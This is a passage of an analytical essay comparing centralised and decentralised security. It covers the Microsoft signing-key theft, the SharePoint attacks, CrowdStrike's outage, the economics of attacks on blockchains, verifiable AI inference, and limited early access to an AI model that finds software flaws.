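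One reply is to have each signer sign every update twice, using schemes from different branches of mathematics, and have the hospital accept only updates with both signatures. If each scheme had a 2% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.04%. The failures might not be independent, because the same AI models can look for weaknesses in both schemes and the same software library may contain both. But a forger would still have to defeat the stronger scheme, so the main drawbacks are longer signatures and more code that could contain bugs.

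The five signers could also use different schemes, with no more than two using the same one. An attacker who broke one scheme could then forge at most two signatures, one fewer than needed.

The other reply is to change the algorithm when it starts to look weak. This works only if the designers made the old one replaceable and the hospital acts in time. The update that installs the new algorithm is normally signed with the old one, so once attackers can forge that signature, the hospital can no longer tell which update is genuine. Changing the algorithm also can't protect encrypted records that someone copied years ago. Marlinspike's argument that a central operator can change a system quickly is strong here.

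### Counting the parties again

A hospital can check how independent its signers are by listing what each one depends on, including employers, software, web pages, cloud companies, courts and algorithms. Under a three-of-five rule, anything that could corrupt three signers at once is a single point of failure. The list has to include permissions as well as keys. Sky Mavis held one key too few to meet Ronin's signing threshold, but its permissions let it meet the threshold anyway, which a list of keys alone would have missed.

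The hospital can then test for anything the list has missed, much as Knight and Leveson did. It could send its signers harmless fake updates that they ought to reject. Suppose three signers each approve 10% of the fakes. If their mistakes are independent, all three should approve the same fake about once in a thousand times. If all three approve the same five of the first hundred, they share a weakness. Some of the fakes should involve a tampered screen, because even a signer who reads carefully may believe what the screen displays.

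Tests like these can find shared weaknesses, but they can't show that such weaknesses are very rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments on software on which lives depend can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Even the 1% risk in the first example would be hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a shared failure was below 1%, someone would have to watch about 300 similar groups for a year and see no such failure.

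Parties can also lose their independence once a system is running. Halpin describes how file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent, designed to work without servers, come to rely on a few fast computers that are always online and effectively act as servers. This can happen without planning, because people choose what is quick and convenient. Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis its permission for a similar reason, to cope with a busy month. The hospital should therefore recount its independent signers whenever one of them changes supplier, software or owner.

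## Does central operation contain damage or spread it?

Most hospitals choose between running a system on their own servers and paying a large company to run it for them. A company with thousands of customers can repair all their systems in an afternoon, but one mistake by the company can also affect them all. A central company could fail less often than its customers would by themselves, as supporters of central operation expect, and still do far more damage with each failure, as opponents expect.

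### One stolen key

When someone logs in to a hosted email service, the login system issues a *token*, a piece of data that names the user and carries the company's digital signature. The mail servers accept any token with a valid signature, so anyone who holds the signing key can open a mailbox without its password.

In May 2023 intruders began breaking into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The most thorough account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to investigate serious incidents. The intruders, whom investigators link to China, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about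 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft made it far more useful to a thief through a series of mistakes:

- It had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Staff changed consumer keys by hand, and after a major cloud outage linked to this procedure, they stopped changing them at all.
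- It had no automatic alert to tell staff that an active key was too old.
- It had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one list, because customers wanted that, but it hadn't properly updated the software that had to tell them apart. Business mail servers therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

With the key and this last flaw, the intruders could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, but they read only the approximately 500 they wanted.

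The State Department, a customer, discovered the intrusion that Microsoft, the central operator, had missed. The department's security staff spotted unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day they received several warnings from an alert they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which monitored a log of access to mailboxes. Microsoft provided that log only with a more expensive licence, so customers on cheaper plans couldn't have set up the same alert.

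Once Microsoft understood the problem, it could fix it for every customer without their having to install anything. By 27 June it had cancelled the key and cleared the credentials that came from it. The intruders almost immediately went back to using phishing emails to try to get into the same mailboxes, which suggests that the fix had worked. But customers also depended on Microsoft to tell them whether they were victims, because in most cases nobody else could find out.

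The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The case is therefore a stronger argument against Microsoft's security in 2023 than against hosting in general. But a customer comparing the companies in 2022 would have had little chance of discovering the difference. When the board finished its work, Microsoft had investigated 46 possible explanations and still didn't know how the intruders had obtained the key.

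### The same company's software on other people's servers

SharePoint is a Microsoft program for storing and sharing documents. Customers can run it on their own servers or use a version that Microsoft hosts. In July 2025 attackers broke into customers' own servers through flaws that did not affect the hosted version, according to Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025).

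According to a Reuters timeline in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025), Microsoft had warning in May, when a researcher won $100,000 for demonstrating an attack at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, but attackers found a way round it. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 7 July. From 18 July one group was also using them to spread ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. By 21 July Microsoft had released complete fixes for every supported version.

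The early break-ins are weak evidence of the harm from slow patching, because even a customer who installed the first patch within the hour was still exposed for almost two weeks. The later break-ins are better evidence. Eye Security's *SharePoint Attacks* (2025) reports that a scan of more than 27,000 servers between 18 and 23 July found 396 compromised systems at 145 organisations. The number was still rising after the complete fixes came out. Eye Security, which sells monitoring, thought that many organisations hadn't yet secured their servers or that attackers were already established inside.

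Each customer had to install the update, replace their SharePoint servers' secret keys and restart the web server, because the attackers had been copying the keys and anyone who had them could get back in after the update. Microsoft also told customers to turn on a feature that scans incoming requests. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) advised anyone who couldn't turn it on to disconnect servers open to the internet. The warning went out on a Saturday, when a small organisation may have had nobody at work who could do any of this.

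| | Signing key, 2023 | SharePoint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the servers | Microsoft | Each customer |
| Cause | A stolen key and a flaw in checking tokens | Flaws in the program and an incomplete patch |
| What attackers could have reached | Essentially every Exchange Online account | More than 9,000 servers |
| Known victims | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | 145 organisations by 23 July |
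| Who noticed | A customer | Security companies |
| What closed the hole | Microsoft cancelled one key | Each customer updated its servers and replaced its keys |
| Who could have acted sooner | Microsoft, by retiring the key in 2021 | Microsoft, with a complete patch on 8 July, and then customers who were slow to install the later one |

The SharePoint attacks hit more organisations than the central failure did, probably because the attackers wanted different things. Spies who can open any mailbox have good reason to open only a few and stay unnoticed, whereas a ransomware gang wants as many victims as it can handle. If a gang had obtained the same key, the first column might look very different.

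Customers who ran SharePoint themselves still depended on Microsoft, which wrote both the program and the patch that failed. Thousands of owners operated the servers, but one company's mistake made them all vulnerable, a common-mode failure. Running the servers themselves did let customers take them offline, whereas an Exchange Online customer who had somehow heard about the stolen key could have escaped it only by giving up the service.

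### What insurers' figures can show

Two cases can't establish whether hosted systems suffer fewer break-ins. Insurers are better placed to find out, since they know what their customers run and who makes a claim. At-Bay, an American company that insures businesses against cyberattacks, has published several comparisons. It pays when a customer is attacked, so it has good reason to measure the risk correctly. But it also sells security monitoring and advises small businesses to move to hosted systems, so its reports are partly advertisements.

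At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings* (2024) compares claims that began with an email, among businesses that had not added a separate email filter.

| Email system | Who runs it | Claims frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Google | 0.053% |
| Microsoft 365 | Microsoft | 0.168% |
| Microsoft Exchange | The business itself | 0.180% |

Businesses that ran Microsoft's email server themselves made only about 7% more claims than businesses whose email Microsoft ran, while users of Microsoft's hosted service made three times as many claims as users of Google's. On these figures, which company a business chooses matters much more than whether it runs the server itself. This may be partly because most of these claims were for financial fraud, and a convincing false invoice does as much harm on one server as on another. At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* also reports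 that the claim rate among Google's customers roughly tripled in a year and went from 54% below the average to 29% below.

The gap is much wider for VPNs, which let staff connect to an office network from elsewhere. According to At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025), businesses that ran their own VPN equipment were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud VPN or none. But businesses with no VPN may have no remote access to attack, so grouping them with cloud VPN users may make cloud VPNs look safer than they are.

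A deeper problem with all these comparisons is that different kinds of firm choose each system. A company that has just moved to the cloud may also have replaced its old computers and hired a security manager. One that still runs its own email server may have set it up fifteen years ago and forgotten about it. At-Bay notes that many Exchange users run versions that Microsoft no longer supports. An insurer can therefore use At-Bay's figures to decide whom to charge more, but they don't show whether a well-run hospital would be safer after moving to the cloud.

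Whether cloud hosting is safer seems to depend partly on an organisation's size. Cyentia's *Cloud Risk Surface Report*, which draws on data from 18,000 organisations, finds that midsize firms operate more safely in the cloud, while larger ones tend to manage their own machines better. It also finds a 144-fold gap between the best and worst cloud providers in how often their machines are exposed, meaning that an attacker could try to break into them. In healthcare, exposure was four to five times as high in the cloud as on the organisations' own premises. These exposure figures measure opportunities for attack rather than break-ins, but they are still evidence against any general rule that hosting is safer.

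### Many owners, one product

In the second half of 2025, a ransomware group called Akira attacked businesses that used VPN devices made by SonicWall. Although the owners ran these devices separately and mostly had no connection to each other, At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) shows that ransomware claims more than doubled from one quarter to the next. Over the year, one claim in three began with a SonicWall device. The group seems to have picked its victims by their equipment, so a firm with $10 million in revenue was as good a target as one with $200 million.

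About two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or at the weekend. The businesses that escaped encryption all had professionals watching their networks round the clock. At-Bay has an interest in this finding because it sells that service, but the finding is plausible, since small firms rarely have staff on watch at night. A firm can buy this kind of central help and still run its own servers.

Claims that began with ransomware at a supplier or customer fell sharply in 2025. At-Bay attributes this to the lack of any equivalent that year to the 2023 attacks on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, or the 2024 attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. A single year's claims can therefore give a misleading picture of the risk from suppliers. The average claim that started with a supplier or customer cost $145,000, compared with $433,000 for one that started with the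 firm's own remote access. A supplier's failure may therefore hurt each firm less while hurting many firms at once, though an average over one quiet year is weak evidence for that.

One reason popular products attract attacks is that an attacker can spread the cost of developing an attack over many victims. Suppose it costs $500,000 to develop a way into a records system, and each hospital that uses the system is worth $2,000 to the attacker. Repeating the attack costs almost nothing, so the attacker would lose $300,000 if 100 hospitals used the system but make $1.5 million if 1,000 did. Each hospital that joins makes the system a slightly more attractive target, which increases the risk to the others.

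Marti (2024), in *Competition and Cybercrime*, matched American hospitals' data breaches with the technology they used and found that hospitals sharing a vendor with other large providers had a higher risk of a breach. Marti also found that hospitals mostly follow their purchasing group or the local market leader when choosing technology, and pay little attention to security. This makes the result more convincing, since careful hospitals are less likely to have gathered around one vendor. But a local leader may also differ from its neighbours in wealth and size, which could affect its risk of a breach.

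Marti recommends using competition law to keep the market from concentrating. That would help against attackers who reuse one method, but it wouldn't protect neglected servers that no large vendor looks after. A market can also become extremely concentrated without a central operator. For example, the 2017 NotPetya attack spread through M.E.Doc, a tax program that Marti says 90% of Ukrainian firms used.

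### Seventy-eight minutes

A central operator can also cause an outage without any attacker. CrowdStrike's program runs on each customer's computer to detect attacks, and its access to Windows is so deep that an error in it can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends out small files of new detection rules. On 19 July 2024, one of these files required the program to check a 21st piece of information when it had received only 20. The program tried to read the missing item, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never read it.

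CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that connected after that were unharmed. But withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, since a crashed computer can't reliably download a correction. The number of Windows machines online didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July. The failures that day also extended beyond the 759 American hospitals where Tully and colleagues saw services disrupted. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024) lists an outage of the IT system that more than half of the UK's general practices use.

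Customers couldn't have prevented this, because even those who chose to stay one or two versions behind on the program received new rule files immediately. CrowdStrike could have prevented most of it by releasing rule files in stages, as it already did with new versions of the program, which went first to its own staff, then to volunteers, and then to everyone. It had exempted the rule files because they were supposed to counter new attacks quickly.

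Failures at cloud companies such as Amazon and Cloudflare spread in a similar way, stopping services that share only a supplier. A hospital may buy its records, telephone and staff-scheduling systems from three firms and discover during an outage that all three rent computers from the same cloud company.

These failures are easy to remember because they hit many organisations at once. The harm from separate owners making slow repairs is harder to see, because clinics that lose their files at different times after failing to update their VPNs rarely make the news. A fair assessment of central updating would compare the CrowdStrike outage with that harm, rather than with an imagined world in which every owner installs every fix on time.

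### Releasing an update in stages

*Staged release* keeps the central updater but limits how much one mistake can break. The operator sends an update to a small group of computers, waits, checks that they still work, and then moves on to a larger group. If something goes wrong, the operator stops the release and restores the old version. CrowdStrike introduced staged release for its rule files after the outage, and let customers decide when and where to install them.

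The delay leaves computers at the back of the queue unprotected until the update reaches them. Suppose an operator has a million computers to update, and one update in 1,000 crashes every machine it reaches. The operator can update them all at once, or it can send the update to 1%, wait an hour, bring the total to 10%, wait another hour, and then send it to the rest. Staff notice any crashes within the first hour. The table shows the average losses per update at two rates of attack, in which attackers would break into either 5 or 500 machines an hour if none had the fix.

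| | All at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that crash | 1,000 | 10 |
| Break-ins during the delay, at 5 an hour | 0 | 9 |
| Break-ins during the delay, at 500 an hour | 0 | 945 |

Staging is clearly better when there are few attackers. Under heavy attack the totals are almost equal, and the operator should shorten the waits because a break-in usually does more harm than a crash. CrowdStrike therefore had a reason to send its rules quickly, but not to skip sending them to a small group first. The faulty file crashed machines so readily that a few minutes on a few hundred of them would probably have revealed the fault.

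The rarer a fault is, the larger the first group to receive an update must be to detect it. If an update crashes one machine in 1,000, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one that crashes, while a group of 10,000 is almost certain to. Someone also has to realise that the update caused the crash.

Staging updates only catches visible faults. A back door like the one in SolarWinds' software would pass from group to group without crashing anything. Staging also wouldn't have helped with the stolen signing key, because the thieves didn't need an update. The equivalent precaution there is to give each group of customers its own key, so that a thief who steals one can't open everybody's mail.

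### Generators and missiles

Dispersal works differently for physical infrastructure. Russian attacks on Ukraine's power stations have made small, scattered generators attractive there. Suppose a city needs 1,000 megawatts, of which hospitals, water pumps and other essential services need 200. If one large station supplies the whole city, a few accurate missiles can cut off everything. With a hundred 10-megawatt generators instead, an attacker has to destroy 81 before the essential services run short.

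An attacker needs another missile for each generator, but can reuse a method of breaking into one SonicWall device on the next with almost no extra effort. Spreading a system over many sites therefore protects it much better against explosives than against malicious code, unless the sites also run different software.

The generators may share other dependencies, such as a single gas pipeline. Most ordinary solar inverters shut down when the grid does, and a manufacturer with a remote connection to thousands of them could be a single point of failure. A hospital with its own generator can operate until its fuel runs out, but then it needs a delivery or the grid. The national grid also lets a region that has lost its generators draw power from one that hasn't. Small generators are most useful when they supplement the grid and can run separately in an emergency.

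### Rarer but larger?

Central operation plausibly makes failures rarer, but larger and more likely to affect everyone at once. If so, which arrangement is better depends on how harm grows with the number of victims.

If each of a country's 1,000 hospitals runs its own records system, and each system has a 2% chance of going down for a day in a given year, about 20 hospitals will lose access to their records each year, usually on different days. If one company runs all the systems and has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere for a day, the average falls to 10 hospitals a year.

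But ambulances can go to another hospital when one hospital's system is down, which they can't do when all 1,000 are down. Suppose, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals down on the same day. Twenty failures a year, each on a different day, then do 20 units of harm. The central system, with a 1% chance each year of taking down all 1,000 hospitals, does an average of 10,000 units a year (1% of 1,000²). That is 500 times as much harm, even though it takes down fewer hospitals on average. To match the separate systems, it would have to fail no more than once in 50,000 years.

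Stolen records are different because a patient whose diagnosis leaks suffers about as much whether or not a million other people's diagnoses leak too. Lowering the average number of stolen records is therefore a real improvement. A hospital might reasonably let a capable company guard its records while keeping a way to work without that company for a few days, such as a local copy of current prescriptions. That copy could also be stolen, but it could be small.

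The evidence supports only part of the hypothesis that central operation makes failures rarer but larger and more correlated. CrowdStrike's outage and the potential reach of the stolen key both fit the claim that failures are larger and more correlated. The evidence that they are rarer is weak because it comes mostly from comparisons between different kinds of firm. The SharePoint and SonicWall attacks show that systems with thousands of separate owners can fail together when one company makes the product. The number of makers may therefore matter as much as the number of operators, and a fair test would need separate counts of each.

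A test of whether central operation contains damage or spreads it would follow the same organisations before and after they moved to a hosted system. It would be most convincing if a government moving 500 agencies chose the order by lottery, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison group. For every failure, researchers would need to know how many organisations used the system, how many failed at the same time, how long they took to recover and who made the software. Most reports give the number of victims but not the number of users who were unaffected.

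Large central failures would take longer to measure. If a cloud company has a 5% chance of a disastrous failure in any year, someone would have to watch one company for about 58 years, or ten similar companies for about six, to be 95% sure of seeing one. The companies would also have to report their near misses. The Cyber Safety Review Board points out that cloud companies don't always disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help. Owners of self-run servers hear about such flaws because they have to install the fix, so hosted systems will look safer than they are until cloud companies publish theirs too.

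## What each model costs, and who pays

Even a defence that prevents break-ins and outages has drawbacks. Somebody has to pay for it, wait for it and learn to use it, and it may give some people power over others.

### Paying strangers to guard a ledger

Anonymous people called miners, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's accounts. They compete to solve a computing puzzle, and about every ten minutes the winner adds a block of transactions to the shared record and receives new bitcoins and fees. If two versions of the record conflict, the network accepts the one with the most computing work behind it. Someone with more computing power than all the honest miners together could therefore buy something, wait for delivery, and then publish a longer record in which the payment never happened.

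The economist Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, calculates what it costs to make such an attack unprofitable:

1. Anyone can mine, so people keep joining until the cost of mining uses up the reward. If the miners supply N units of computing power, each costing c for the time it takes to add a block, and the payment per block is p, then N × c = p.
2. An attacker needs A times the honest miners' power, where A is more than 1, for as long as the honest miners take to add t blocks. This costs A × t × N × c.
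3. The attack loses money only if that cost exceeds V, the value the attacker could take.

Replacing N × c with p gives the inequality:

**p > V / (A × t)**

In Budish's main example, the attacker spends an hour making payments and the sellers wait an hour before delivering. The cheapest attack then uses 1.43 times the honest miners' power (A) for about 14 blocks (t), so A × t is about 20 and the payment per block must exceed 5% of V. Deterring a $1 billion theft would require paying miners $50 million a block. At 144 blocks a day, that is $7.2 billion a day, or $2.6 trillion a year. If each block holds 2,000 transactions, each transaction's share would be $25,000, even for buying a coffee. Miners have received about $250,000 a block in recent years, which by the same arithmetic deters only thefts of up to $5 million.

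Protecting a prize 1,000 times as large costs 1,000 times as much. Budish credits an early version of this point to Buterin, who complained in 2016 that in Bitcoin's design the "cost of attack and cost of defense are at a 1:1 ratio".

Law and reputation are cheaper because they have economies of scale. A bank robber has to get past the guards, then the police, and may then go to prison. The same police can protect thousands of banks, as long as robbers don't attack them all at once, and the threat of prison deters many would-be robbers, so the courts never have to try them. Budish estimates that security costs the US financial system at most 0.1% of the value of its transactions. He reaches this generous upper limit by counting about $1 trillion a year as security costs, which is roughly the output of the whole financial industry plus all spending on police, courts and prisons.

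But customers of central institutions pay for more than security. Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024), in *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, cite an estimate that payment companies took in $2.2 trillion worldwide in 2022, and note that free entry stops any one miner from setting prices. Budish accepts that market power is a real cost. He objects to how the cost of Bitcoin's security would grow if the world's finance came to depend on it, and that objection holds even if card fees are high.

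His argument covers only systems that anonymous strangers can join. A hospital with five known signers doesn't have to pay them in proportion to what a thief could steal, because it can sue them.

### Can a ledger fine its attackers?

Nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum. Among the attacks on smaller currencies whose proceeds are known, the largest took $18.6 million from Bitcoin Gold in 2018. Budish thinks Bitcoin may owe its safety to miners' specialised chips, which he values at about $12.5 billion and which are useless for almost anything else. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's chips would become worthless, which makes an attack roughly 2,500 times as expensive as in the first calculation. But this protection depends on an attack ruining honest owners as well, and someone who had bet on a fall in the price might want that to happen.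 Traders held about $24 billion of bitcoin futures on the main cryptocurrency exchanges in April 2024.

Ethereum is designed to punish only the attacker. Its voters lock up their stake as a deposit, and a block becomes final only when voters with at least two-thirds of the stake sign it. If two conflicting blocks both became final, voters with at least a third of the stake must have signed both (2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3). Their signatures prove that they did, so the system can confiscate their deposits, which is called *slashing*.

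Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, prove that slashing can make an attack expensive without hurting honest voters, but only if the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake and messages arrive within a known time. If such an attacker loses a third of all the stake, they have less than a third left, so honest voters hold most of what remains and can agree on the punishment. An attacker with two-thirds or more could withdraw their deposits before they are slashed. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, even an attacker with a third of the stake may sell everything before honest voters notice the attack.

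In systems like Bitcoin, where honest miners may drop out and return, targeted punishment fails against anyone who controls half the resources. Two equal groups could each build a record while ignoring the other, and a latecomer couldn't tell which group was honest.

Where slashing works, it would make attacks much cheaper to deter. Budish calculates that deterring a $100 billion attack would cost about $100 billion a year if the attacker lost the whole deposit, compared with about two and a half times the world's annual output if not. But slashing does much less against someone who only wants to stop the system. Voters with more than a third of the stake can do that by staying silent, and Ethereum fines silence slowly because an honest voter may have lost their connection. Budish estimates that halting Ethereum for a day would cost the attacker only 0.09% of the honest stake, and halting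 it for a week 4.68%.

Leshno and colleagues think payments to miners were never an effective defence, because Bitcoin's software can't identify or punish an attacker. They think attackers are more likely to be deterred by the prospect that Bitcoin's users would notice a false record and restore the true one by hand. The researchers designed a variant, Stubborn Nakamoto, in which each computer waits before treating an entry as final, then never reverses it. Even an attacker with unlimited money can't undo a payment, but can halt the system until people outside it agree how to restart it. The researchers prove that some outside help is unavoidable.

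Under their design, an attack that would have stolen money halts the system instead, which is usually better for a payment system. Budish asks what the anonymous part adds if outsiders have to rescue it. He imagines Goldman Sachs waiting for the "Bitcoin community" to decide whether it gets billions of dollars back. A bank with access to good courts has little reason to accept that risk, but someone whose own government has frozen their account might accept it.

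One less ambitious reply is to put more transactions in each block. With 1,000 times as many, each transaction's share of the cost of deterring a $1 billion theft would fall from $25,000 to $25, though a busier system might also make larger thefts possible. Another is to use the miners' computers for something useful. This would waste less electricity, but *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) finds that the cost of a majority attack would still be proportional to the value of the reward. The economists Gans and Halaburda are more pessimistic than Budish. They show that an attacker can profit from the rewards for the false blocks before stealing anything, so lasting security has to come from outside the network.

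### From several hundred dollars to nothing

Szabo thought central institutions were the expensive option. He claimed that relying on certificate authorities had cost the web billions of dollars in fees and in connections that people left unprotected. He also suspected that lawyers and auditors favoured designs that needed their services.

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. A program on a website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt's computers automatically check that the server controls the domain name. The service now protects hundreds of millions of websites. Unlike Verisign's staff, it doesn't check which company is behind a website, but confirming control of the name is enough to encrypt a connection.

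Szabo was therefore right that staff were the main expense, but wrong if he thought a central authority would always need so many. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group runs Let's Encrypt with money from donors and corporate sponsors. Websites that use it no longer pay for certificates, but they still depend on a central authority, and now also on its donors and sponsors continuing to fund it.

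A website can also switch to another authority within minutes, because browsers accept certificates in the same format from all of them. Most hospitals can't change their records system so easily. *Lock-in* is the cost of leaving a supplier, and it lets the supplier charge more than a competitor would. If a hospital had to spend $3 million to move its records to a new system it would use for five years, its current vendor could charge up to $600,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching saved money. A shared format for patient records would reduce the cost of switching without decentralising anything.

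### Waiting for a proof

A company that runs an AI model can answer a customer in seconds, but the customer can't see whether it used the model it advertised or a cheaper one. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the company show, without revealing private data, that it ran a stated computation.

Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the zkLLM system needs over 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. Another system takes two to four minutes to prove one step of light retraining, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proofs take this long because they must account for every intermediate value and use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, whereas AI chips get their speed from approximate arithmetic on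 small ones.

The time these checks take is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though it ran on a faster chip and doesn't hide the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that took milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with the 388 seconds zkLLM took to produce a proof. In this check, the company reveals only the values along a path through the network, which is presumably weaker evidence than a proof of every step.

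A proof that the right model ran doesn't hide the customer's question from the company. Multiparty computation can, but *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that a three-party system took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. Slow connections cause only part of the delay, since *Federated Inference* (2026) measured a 50- to 200-fold slowdown on small models running on a single laptop.

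Trusted hardware is far quicker than joint computation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which it added less than 7% overhead, while *EnclaveX* (2026) found that customers waited 11 to 38% longer for the first token. Physical attacks can defeat trusted hardware, but a hospital currently has little choice but to use it for an AI assistant that doctors use all day. Joint computation adds almost no overhead when three hospitals are only adding up their infection counts, and they have no good reason to trust an outsider instead.

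Buterin acknowledges in his 2025 essay on openness that designers have to give up some optimisations to make a product verifiable, and that an open product is harder to build a business on. Huang's chips illustrate both problems, since the most inspectable designs use older technology and a competitor can copy whatever he publishes. A company that keeps its design secret can use what it gains to make a faster or cheaper product, and most customers will notice that before they notice that they can't verify the design.

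### Losing the key

The programmer Stefan Thomas forgot the password to a device holding the keys to 7,002 bitcoins, and no bank could reset it for him. The device allows ten guesses before it locks permanently, and by January 2021 he had used eight.

The analysis company Chainalysis estimated at about that time that a fifth of all existing bitcoin, then worth around $140 billion, was in lost or otherwise stranded wallets. The figure is rough because a coin whose key is lost looks the same on the blockchain as one its owner is saving. Even half that share would be a tenth of all bitcoin, and few banks could lose a tenth of their customers' deposits and stay in business.

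With social recovery, an owner might name five guardians, such as relatives, a lawyer and a bank, and let any three restore access. If each guardian independently has a 10% chance of being unreachable when needed, recovery fails less than 1% of the time. But any three guardians could also conspire to take the money. The owner can make that harder by not telling the guardians who the others are, and by adding a delay to allow time to cancel a false request.

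Owners choose these new trusted parties, but they also have to keep the list up to date as people die, move away or fall out, which a bank's customers never have to do. The bank is more convenient, but an impostor who can persuade its help desk may also get into the account.

### Cutting off a customer

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how central services give governments power over foreigners. Global networks, such as those for payments and data, tend to grow around a few hubs because everyone wants to connect where others already have. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or shut an opponent out, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

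Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union. SWIFT was set up to help banks communicate, which shows that a service can become a weapon even if nobody designed it to be one.

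In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's actions against Israel. Such sanctions make it risky for American companies to serve the person named. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, and that it had never suspended services to the court as a whole.

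Microsoft's account leaves it unclear whether the company or the court made the final decision. Either way, a prosecutor working in the Netherlands lost his email because his court used an American supplier. He could replace one mailbox quickly, but the court would need much longer to replace every system it gets from Microsoft. Singer and Bishop's warning about coercion applies here.

A network with no hub is harder to use in this way, but people it harms have nobody to ask for help. Payments that no government can block are as useful to extortionists as to dissidents. Budish cites a study which found that illegal activity accounted for 46% of the bitcoin transactions that didn't involve exchanges, though the data are old and the share may well have changed.

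### Who had no choice?

The table shows who usually bears each cost.

| Cost | Decentralised defence | Centralised defence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Users, through fees and new coins that dilute their savings | Customers, through fees, and taxpayers, who fund the courts and police |
| Speed | Whoever waits for a proof or for enough signatures | Customers, when only the company can make a repair |
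| Effort | Users, who look after keys and guardians | The company's staff, until a customer wants to leave |
| Recovery from mistakes | Users and the helpers they have named | The company or its insurer if money can repair the loss, and otherwise the victim |
| Power over others | Victims of people whom nobody can cut off | Anyone who depends on a company that a government can command |

Budish cites estimates that bitcoin mining uses 0.3 to 0.8% of the world's electricity. The resulting pollution affects people who have never owned a coin, such as the neighbours of a power station that supplies miners. Unlike someone who buys bitcoin and loses the key, they did not choose to take the risk. Ethereum's deposits avoid nearly all of this electricity use and pollution, which is a strong reason to prefer them even if slashing never catches anyone.

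Central services also leave outsiders to bear losses. A hospital that picks the cheapest vendor keeps the saving, while its patients bear most of the harm if their records leak. They didn't choose the vendor, and in an emergency they may not have chosen the hospital. The same problem would arise if the hospital ran the records system itself, because it could save money on its own security staff just as easily. Under Varian's rule, whoever could have prevented the losses most cheaply pays for them, which would give the hospital or its vendor a reason to spend more on security under either arrangement. The rule works only if patients find out about the leak and can show who caused it, and a vendor that keeps its systems closed to inspection makes both harder.

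## Who should hold AI that finds security flaws?

An AI model that is good at finding software flaws can help a vendor fix its products or help a thief break into them, so the model's developer has to decide who may use it. The developer can give defenders early access, sell access to everyone, or publish the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. A model with public weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone can download and run it.

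### Defenders first

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which later found the weakness in HAWK. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations to secure their own software, rather than releasing it to the public. The programme's web page, *Project Glasswing*, names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners and describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. If attackers get a similar model within months, they won't be able to use any flaws the partners have fixed by then.

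This arrangement is close to d/acc in putting defence first, except that one company picks the defenders. Choosing large suppliers makes sense because one fix by Apple protects everyone who installs it, including hospitals that never use the model. A hospital that wrote its own records software would benefit much less.

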